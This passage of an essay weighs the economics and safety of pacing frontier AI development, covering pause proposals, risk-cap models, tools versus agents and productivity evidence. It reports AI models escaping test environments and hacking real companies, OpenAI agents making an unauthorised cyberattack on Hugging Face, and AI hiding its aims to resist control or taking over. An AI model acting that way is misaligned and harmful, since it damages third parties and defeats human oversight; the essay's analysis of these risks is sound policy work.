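Opponents of fast development reply that slow adoption gives no protection against a system that is still in the laboratory. During tests in 2026, some advanced models broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They could answer that giving a model access to outside computers is already a form of deployment, and that better security would have stopped these escapes. But if deployment begins in the laboratory, the caution of hospitals and banks comes too late to prevent harm during testing.

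*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the claim that control needs no technical breakthrough, and it calls for urgent progress on alignment. Limits on an AI's access depend on the software that enforces them, and a system skilled at breaking into computers might get round it. The limits also cost money. A bank that lets its fraud program read records but not freeze accounts must pay staff to act on its warnings, and a competitor that removes the restriction can save those wages. The precautions Narayanan and Kapoor rely on therefore reduce the productivity gains that make AI worth adopting.

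In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In a July 2026 lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan made an exception for a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that does the same in turn. He still thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. But many opponents fear recursive self-improvement most, and the largest growth forecasts depend on something very like it.

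Some economists who doubt the boom do not dismiss the danger. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu attributes the escapes to "distorted intelligence", roughly what Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification. He expects more malfunctions as people demand more of AI, and wants to confine it to safe uses. Joshua Gans replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent, a combination AI safety researchers have long feared. He also thinks that strict confinement would prevent useful experiments and that people can learn to manage the risks as they appear. Goldin warns that an AI agent that escaped human control would be equally dangerous whether it came from the United States or China, and he calls for international cooperation.

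As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person can accept their view of the economy without accepting their view of safety. If the gains are small and the danger is serious, the case for developing AI is much weaker. In the earlier example, cutting the value of success from 126 to 102 lowers the risk cutoff from about 21% to about 2%.

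## The case for slower or narrower development

The risk cutoff treats the chance of catastrophe as a fixed number that people must accept or refuse. Dario Amodei objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Those who want slower development or more limited systems agree with him on this point. They think people could keep most of the gain with much less risk.

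The earlier example shows why delay could be worthwhile. With success worth 126 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, going ahead had an expected value of 0.8 × 126 = 100.8. Suppose that delay lowers the value of success to 124, because people wait longer for cures and higher incomes, but halves the risk to 10%. The expected value rises to 0.9 × 124 = 111.6. Even lowering the risk from 20% to 18% would be enough to justify the delay. The case for delay therefore depends on whether people can use the extra time to make AI safer.

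### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development of the most capable, or frontier, models. Its co-founder Jack Clark, speaking to CNN, likened his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, Quartz (2026) reported. The next month, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories.

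The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". They wanted companies to have the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had a personal reason to dislike delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, two developments had persuaded him: AI was increasingly helping to develop more advanced AI, and OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on the company Hugging Face.

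Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Researchers would use the time to align models with human values, to work out what happens inside them, and to test them. Today's models are useful for this work, he argues, because they show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His plan has three steps:

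1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they can, although compliance would be hard to verify.

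Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither company can take the other two steps alone.

### Four ways to slow a laboratory

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, set out more detailed rules in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The group would start with the simplest rule, move to only one of the two intermediate rules, and then work towards the rule it prefers.

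| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause frontier development | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data for later, and their staff could still make models more efficient |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Safety research can also make models more capable |
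| Allow only older models to help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap the risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Outside assessors must estimate the risk well and resist pressure from companies |

The publication requirement is meant to solve an enforcement problem. A regulator could rarely tell safety research from research on stronger models, since much work contributes to both. But a company that used its safety share to build stronger models would have to publish what it learned, so its competitors would benefit from research it alone had paid for.

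The rule about older models would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly would therefore expect the rule to change little, so they have little reason to oppose it.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk because it rewards safety directly. A company could meet the cap by using a safer but less efficient method, or by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. A cap would also slow development mainly near the end, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI could help with safety work, whereas fixed shares of computing power add most of their extra time early, when models are still fairly weak.

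The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. It supposes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Capping the risk might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, so a monthly cap has to become stricter as development slows.

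The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. In the earlier example, the risk cutoff was about 21%, so a 40% risk would still be a reason not to build such AI at all. On these figures, pacing by one country is much better than racing, but it does not make AI development safe enough to be worthwhile.

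The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI can do all software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all want companies and the government to try a moderate version immediately, such as a small minimum share for safety research.

### Gan's model of a safety limit and a deadline

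A country that strictly limits the danger from AI may need more time than its lead over rivals allows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines when a government could keep two promises, a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard rate, which is the monthly chance of permanently losing control of AI. The deadline limits how many months late AI may reach any level of capability.

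At full speed, the laboratory in the model uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research to build stronger AI models, and 5% for safety research to make all later AI models less dangerous. Total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger AI models speed up the research that produces their successors.

The hazard rate is (h + k × v) × e^(−S), where h is the monthly danger of having a model as capable as the present one, v is the speed at which capability rises, k is the danger from each unit of increase in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate.

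Slowing down reduces the danger that building stronger models adds each month, but the laboratory takes longer to reach the same capabilities, so the total danger from building them stays the same. People also spend more months exposed to the risk that exists at any pace of development. Without safety research, therefore, steady slowing makes a catastrophe more likely.

Gan then calculates how long the laboratory needs to make its final model safe enough:

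1. Without any safety knowledge, simply having the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month. (A rate can exceed 1. This one means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.)
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The hazard rate must fall by a factor of 2.82 / 0.0492, which is about 57.
3. A 57-fold cut takes 5.8 halvings.
4. Even if the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes at least 2.9 months. The whole cut takes about 17 months.
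5. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more. The laboratory therefore has 30 months.

A laboratory that spent everything on safety could achieve the cut in 17 months, within the 30 available, but it would never build the final model. Safety research might also be less productive than Gan assumes. If it were less than 57% as productive, the cut would take more than 30 months, and no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

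Gan's main policy is for the laboratory to do only safety research for a year before it develops AI further. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then carry out the development it would have done at full speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It puts the other seven-eighths into safety research, and AI reaches each level of capability exactly 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The policy satisfies both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, he cannot say whether any policy would work.

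The table compares this policy with full speed and with two cheaper versions. A productivity of 1 is the value that Gan assumes.

| Policy | Lowest safety productivity at which both promises hold | Risk of catastrophe | Value of AI services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at 1 | 75% at 1 | None |
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% |
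| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power to safety | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |
| One year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% |

Giving up 13% of five years' services lowers the risk from 75% to 8%, but customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because AI services grow so fast in the model that the first two years account for about 7% of their total value.

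Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the laboratory does. But customers and investors pay for that growth, so a company with no sales for two and a half years might be unable to keep buying chips. The version with 7.5 months of safety research is more plausible because customers get 39% of the computing power, though it leaves no margin if the research yields less than expected.

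Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of allowable delay from the AI Futures Project's example, and he derives the productivity of safety research from the group's estimate that a cap could lower the risk to 40%. These numbers are judgments, and nobody has measured how well safety research works. His results therefore show what a government could promise if safety research worked about as well as the group supposes, but they cannot show that pacing works.

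In Gan's model, some popular rules increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Minimum shares of computing power raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring older models raises it by 16.8, because both keep the laboratory at dangerous levels of capability for longer. Even then, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and passes through the dangerous levels faster. That benefit could disappear if rapid catching-up is itself dangerous, a possibility the model leaves out.

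When safety research works, an early pause usually helps most because the findings protect every later AI model. By about month 16, pausing with the usual safety effort adds more danger than it removes. Waiting is better only if later AI models make safety research much more productive, as Nick Bostrom has suggested they might, and early findings also become outdated. When both effects are modeled, the best time to begin a one-year pause is month 9, which leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%.

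### Speed limits while people learn

A government might also slow AI to find out how dangerous it is. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo describe two ways to find out. People can learn by doing, which means using a technology on a larger scale and seeing what happens, but they may be unable to reverse the expansion if it proves harmful. They can also learn by waiting, which means keeping the technology at its present scale while side effects come to light, but this delays the benefits.

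Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which the government caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, based on what people have learned so far. They prove that no other rule or tax gives a better guaranteed result when the government does not know what the company knows, or how far the company ignores harm to others.

The government first works out the path it would choose with its own information, then forbids the company to go faster. A company that keeps more of the gains, or suffers less of the harm, will often go as fast as the cap allows, and society then gets the path the government would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it has probably seen signs of danger or wants to be able to stop later. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society, anything worrying enough to slow the company is a reason for society to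 slow down too. So the result is at least as good as if the government had controlled the technology itself.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Sytsma reports that they found gradual adoption can be best because it gives society time to learn about the risks. Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in 2025. According to his companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), learning about a technology by adopting it generally favours faster adoption.

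The value of delay depends on the harm. People may discover errors in medical advice or new kinds of fraud only after many of them use AI, so slowing its adoption would also delay the evidence. But neither use nor waiting would reveal much about a system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to resist human control. Delay would help with that danger mainly if researchers used the time to learn how to examine the system's internal workings.

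Koh and Sanguanmoo consider one company and a government that can enforce its cap. In their model, a company that saw signs of danger might slow down voluntarily. If a competitor were close behind, it might keep going.

### Tools instead of agents

Another way to lower the risk is to build AI that helps people but does not act for them. Sytsma's simulations for RAND give an idea of how much growth this would give up. In "Tool World", which has only AI tools, AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to normal growth. In "Agent World", the economy grows by 4% to 6% a year on average and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

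The most extreme simulations, some of which make Agent World's economy several orders of magnitude larger, raise that last figure considerably. With a constant growth gap of 3.8 percentage points a year, the average across simulations, Agent World's economy would be only about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. With the median gap of 2.6 points, it would be about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the simulations, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

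Still, a society that chose tools would give up nearly all the extra growth in Sytsma's model, far more than Gan's customers lose by waiting. In return, it would depend less on unproven safety research.

Sytsma calculates that greater safety and other benefits outside his model would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the growth lost by 2045. That is not a very high price. If a catastrophe destroyed only 30 years of output at today's level, lowering its probability by 4 to 9 percentage points would be worth as much.

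Some of the most valuable uses of AI may not need agents. Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. It could help researchers as AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, already does. People would still have to choose and run the experiments, so research would speed up less than if machines did everything.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also prefer tools, but they reject lost growth as the right measure of the downside. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They argue that once people have met their needs, more income adds little to well-being, while more production damages the environment. They also think companies that compete for profit and speed are unlikely to build AI that serves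 human well-being.

Some advocates of slower or narrower development would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several basic needs at once without pushing any single aim to an extreme. Governments would cap data centres' energy use and might set budgets for computing power. AI laboratories could become non-profits under collective ownership, or countries could develop AI together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

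O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to do the work that people dislike. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs most exposed to automation, by 2013 estimates, tended to be less satisfying. By 2023 estimates, that pattern weakens or even reverses, so AI now threatens many jobs that people value. The researchers would use the productivity gains to guarantee people socially useful jobs, because a universal basic income might leave recipients without a purpose.

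Satisficing could help with badly specified goals. A system meant to ensure everyone has enough food has less reason to keep taking over farmland than one that must maximise output. But satisficing would not prevent goal misgeneralisation, since the system might never learn the modest goal it was given. The claim that extra income adds little also applies mainly to rich countries. Even there, people have medical needs that money cannot yet meet, and supporters of AI expect some of the largest gains in medicine.

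Companies would be tempted to evade any rule that limited AI to tools rather than agents. Sytsma cites the independent researcher Gwern, who argues that agents outperform tools across many tasks. If they do, customers will pay for them. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, since a short program can turn a system that recommends actions into one that carries them out.

### China, profits and the White House

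The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival will not. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. On this view, the United States could slow down for a time and speed up again if China came close.

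Racing might not preserve the American lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from determined foreign governments, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters. Amodei also wants to protect the lead, by keeping advanced chips from rivals and preventing them from stealing or copying American models.

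Safety research need not delay AI if it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan estimates in his companion paper that this could lower the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Customers would lose 11.5% of their services during the 18 months. These estimates rest on the same kind of judgments as those in his other paper. Even so, a country that fears losing its lead has no reason to reject this form of safety research.

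A longer delay would need an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could gain years or even decades. But if the agreement collapsed, countries could turn their unused computing power to AI development all at once, and progress might be faster and more dangerous than before. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance.

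Other critics doubt the companies' motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints about the employees' letter, including virtue signalling and an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Critics also asked why the industry needs Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and slower development could benefit the companies already ahead. A rule requiring most computing power to serve customers might even raise their revenue in the short run.

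AI companies have a fair reason not to stop on their own, since a company that did would lose business to its competitors and reduce the total danger only a little. OpenAI also says that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. Outside evaluators would make it easier to see whether companies keep their promises, whatever their motives.

Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible, and it is racing to build superintelligence to gain the influence to do so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well. Because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, he doesn't consider that influence worth encouraging the race.

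The governments that would have to cooperate have so far refused. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and keep China out of AI governance. Each government sees a slowdown as helping the other, so there is no obvious way to begin Amodei's third step.

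Even modest regulation meets resistance. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Jeremy Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. His reply answers the claim that rules would ruin the AI industry, though most of those industries do not have to slow their own technical progress.

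Some supporters of pacing look for ways around the refusal. The AI Futures Project thinks state governments or agreements between companies could enforce some of its rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises the government to avoid overregulation for now while it builds the capacity to regulate well later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure how much automated research will speed up AI, so they propose measures that would be useful regardless.

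These measures are much easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up much growth yet. But they lower the risk only if a government later uses the powers it has built. The AI Futures Project warns that a government waiting for a clear milestone might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after AI had passed more dangerous ones.

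## How large the productivity gains are so far, and who receives them

The more AI adds to output, the more a society gives up by slowing it down. Researchers have measured large productivity gains on single tasks and smaller ones in firms, but they can barely detect any in national statistics.

### Gains on single tasks

*Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026), a review for the École normale supérieure's AI and Society Institute, puts the usual gain on a single task at 14% to 40%. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, also describes trials with results outside that range.

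| Work | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents at one firm | 14% more problems solved per hour; about 35% for novices, almost nothing for the most experienced |
| Consulting, on tasks within AI's abilities | 758 consultants | 12% more tasks, 25% faster, 40% higher quality |
| Consulting, on a task chosen to be beyond AI | The same trial | 19% less likely to reach the right answer |
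| Professional writing | 453 graduates | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Programming | 4,867 developers at three companies | 26% more tasks completed |
| Legal work | 137 law students | Productivity up 50% to 130% on five of six kinds of task |
| Programming by experts | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% more time |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Writing a document in 40% less time means writing 67% more documents per hour, whereas the consultants' 40% is a rise in quality. Some of the figures are also imprecise. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), who ran the trials with 4,867 developers, report a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

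The 16 expert developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. But the trial was small and tested tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about current ones. The legal trial, published in April 2026, used a newer type of model and found some of the largest gains.

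### From more code to more software

Software is the best place to see what happens to these gains later, because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests that each engineer completed. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the product.)

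*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. AI did not cause all of the increase. The paper compared developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied the number of requests by 1.46.

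Even that estimate is uncertain. Two stricter methods give gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically conclusive, though He and colleagues think these methods miss part of an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit how much AI its developers could use. The gain was about 12% in code from before 2022, compared with 44% in newer code, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

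Reviewers also had more code to check. The total number of requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

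So the company became faster partly by reducing human oversight. People approved more of the work and commented on a smaller share of it. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect oversight to become a larger part of people's jobs.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output had grown once developers used all three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

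| Output | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Each stage combines output from the previous stage with human effort, and a surplus of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean neither could replace the other at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is ((X^(−3) + H^(−3)) / 2)^(−1/3), where X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1.

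Doubling X alone raises output by 21%. Multiplying X by ten raises output by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. Doubling both X and human effort would double output. The software company avoided this limit by also having AI do some of the human stage.

Demirer and colleagues found that releases of new apps had generally increased since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could provide some of the benefit.

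### Why firms gain less than their workers

AI use is now widespread but uneven. By December 2025, 35.9% of American workers said they used generative AI, according to Hazan. In Europe, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years. About 52% of large firms used it, compared with 17% of small ones.

Most executives report little effect so far. Hazan cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80% of whom had seen no change in sales per employee over three years. Yet AI adoption among the firms surveyed rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026. In PwC's 2024 survey of chief executives, only 30% said AI had increased their revenue, and 22% said their costs had risen. Productivity may have risen even where sales per employee did not, since competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers.

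Rinehart describes a European Investment Bank paper on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, which estimates that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%. Firms that adopt AI may already have been better run, so to isolate AI's effect, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. The gain went to medium and large firms, and it was greater at firms that also spent more on software and training.

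Part of the gain disappears because people have to check what AI produces. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday in which reviewing and correcting AI's work took up 37% to 40% of the time it saved. Workers also can't shorten some tasks on their own. In a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, those with an AI tool spent 31% less time on email but just as long in meetings.

Firms also have to reorganise before they can use a new technology fully. In older multi-storey factories, one engine drove every machine through shafts. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners replaced these buildings with single-storey ones. Measured productivity can fall during such a change. If five of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning how it works, sales per worker drop by about 5%, although the firm is building something valuable that its accounts do not show. Economists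 call this fall, and the rise that follows it, the productivity J-curve.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for a delay, but people can use it to excuse almost any disappointing result. Personal computers began to spread through offices in the late 1970s, but the productivity boom came only in 1995. Anyone who expects AI to follow the same path should say when they expect productivity growth to pick up, because without a date no figures could be evidence against their view.

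### The national figures

Output per hour at American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%. Since late 2019, growth has averaged 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Output per hour is now almost 5% higher than it would have been at the older rate.

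The timing makes it hard to credit AI with much of the faster growth. Growth sped up three years before ChatGPT appeared. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, then by 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the latest year. So growth slowed while AI was improving and more firms were adopting it.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. Bontadini, Corrado and two colleagues, whose work Hazan summarises, attribute about half of productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI-related capital, but that includes ordinary software, and more than half of the period came before ChatGPT. In an earlier analysis, quoted in Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*, Goldman found the improvement in productivity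 mainly in technology and related industries, which have some of the best uses for AI. The bank still thought it "probably premature" to credit AI with all of it.

National figures are also too imprecise to test the sceptics' estimates. They can show that there has been no boom, but not whether there has been a small gain or none. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its growth figures for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 percentage points each, far more than the yearly effect Acemoglu expects from AI.

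### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no general loss of jobs in a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from the records of the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, employment should be falling in the jobs it can do.

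Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, while base pay hardly changed. It was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

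Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. Those rates now look less likely to be the full explanation, because the gap kept widening long after they peaked. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson's team excludes technology firms, which might have overhired during the pandemic, and when it accounts for remote work.

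Other objections are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs that need similar education, although AI might affect educated workers because it is good at what they learned from textbooks. Employment in more and less exposed jobs also diverged at times before ChatGPT. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. But government payroll records show a broadly similar pattern, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found comparable effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

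Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale found "no strong evidence" in monthly employment data that AI was affecting jobs. The Budget Lab had also checked whether more displaced workers than usual were moving into new occupations, and found no unusual increase. But that test would miss much of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, because graduates who haven't been hired don't yet have an occupation to move from.

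Rinehart suggests that AI may be hurting young workers by disrupting hiring rather than by doing their jobs. Applicants can now send out hundreds of AI-written applications, and employers can easily post vacancies they may not mean to fill, so it is harder for either side to tell whether the other is serious. Beginners often lack the references and contacts that set experienced workers apart. If this is the main cause of young workers' difficulties, better ways of matching people to jobs would help more than slowing AI down.

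The gap is puzzling because AI often helped beginners most in the experiments. One possible explanation is that experts need less help from beginners when they have a tool that can bring a beginner's work close to expert level. Hiring fewer beginners would save money now but could later leave too few people able to judge AI's work well, since that takes years of practice. Practising with AI may not be enough. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students, those who had used a standard version of GPT-4 did 17% worse after losing access to it than students who never had access. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the problem.

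### Workers, owners and suppliers

Workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. (This figure is not directly comparable with the shares of gross domestic income given earlier, which cover the whole economy.) After inflation, hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as output per hour.

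If labour's share of output is 53% and falls by one percentage point, output has to grow by 1.9% to keep workers' pay from falling. Offsetting a one-point loss every year would take almost all of today's productivity growth. The timing makes it hard to attribute to AI either that growth or the fall in labour's share, which began decades before ChatGPT.

Direct studies have not found that AI lowers pay. In the European Investment Bank's data, wages rose at firms that adopted AI. In Denmark, researchers linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to employment records. AI saved the workers 2.8% of their time on average and had no measurable effect on their pay or employment. Even if everyone in an economy saved that much time and spent it producing, the result would be a one-time rise in output of only 2.9%. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover chatbots rather than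 agents.

Some of the gain goes to the companies that supply AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while the number of pull requests rose only 1.7-fold. The tool still costs far less than a developer's salary, so the company may well benefit overall, but each additional pull request is becoming more expensive. Bontadini and colleagues expect the gains to differ by region too, with AI adding up to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe. Altman's question of who owns the machines therefore also arises between countries.

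### Figures that would settle the dispute

Rinehart borrows a distinction from economists at the Federal Reserve and elsewhere. Some inventions, like the light bulb, raise productivity once without affecting later growth. Others, like the electric dynamo, keep raising it for decades as firms reorganise around them. A third group, like the microscope, improves research and so can raise the long-run growth rate. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns one-time gains from AI, with some early signs of gains that continue as firms reorganise. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI improving research with almost no human involvement.

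Present figures therefore cannot refute those forecasts, since nobody has yet measured an economy in which AI does most of the research. The figures don't support the forecasts either, because writing more code is not the same as making more discoveries. The effect of bottlenecks may carry over to future systems. Amodei, for example, expects the time that experiments take to limit progress in biology.

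The table lists results that would favour one side or the other over the next few years.

| Measure | Latest figure | Would favour the growth camp | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in American output per hour | 2.1% over the latest year | Several years above 3%, the rate of the computer boom | Still about 2% after most firms have adopted AI |
| Finished software | Releases up 30%, commits up 180% | Releases and use catch up with commits | Commits keep rising, but releases and use do not |
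| Executives who report no change in sales per employee | More than 80% | The share falls as firms use more agents | The share stays about the same |
| Discoveries per researcher | Declining in many fields | A lasting rise | More papers, but no more discoveries |

The last measure matters most for the largest forecasts but is the hardest to obtain, because people disagree about what counts as a discovery. Growth in output per hour is easier to observe, but it would change only after AI had transformed research and firms had put the results to use. Several more years of 2% growth would be strong evidence against Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, but much weaker evidence against a forecast of explosive growth by the end of the century.

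## How likely loss of control is

Nobody can measure the chance of permanently losing control of AI the way statisticians measure output per hour every quarter, because such a loss has never happened and could happen only once. The evidence is indirect and consists of expert opinion, cases of AI systems misbehaving, and the results of researchers' tests of those systems.

### What experts believe

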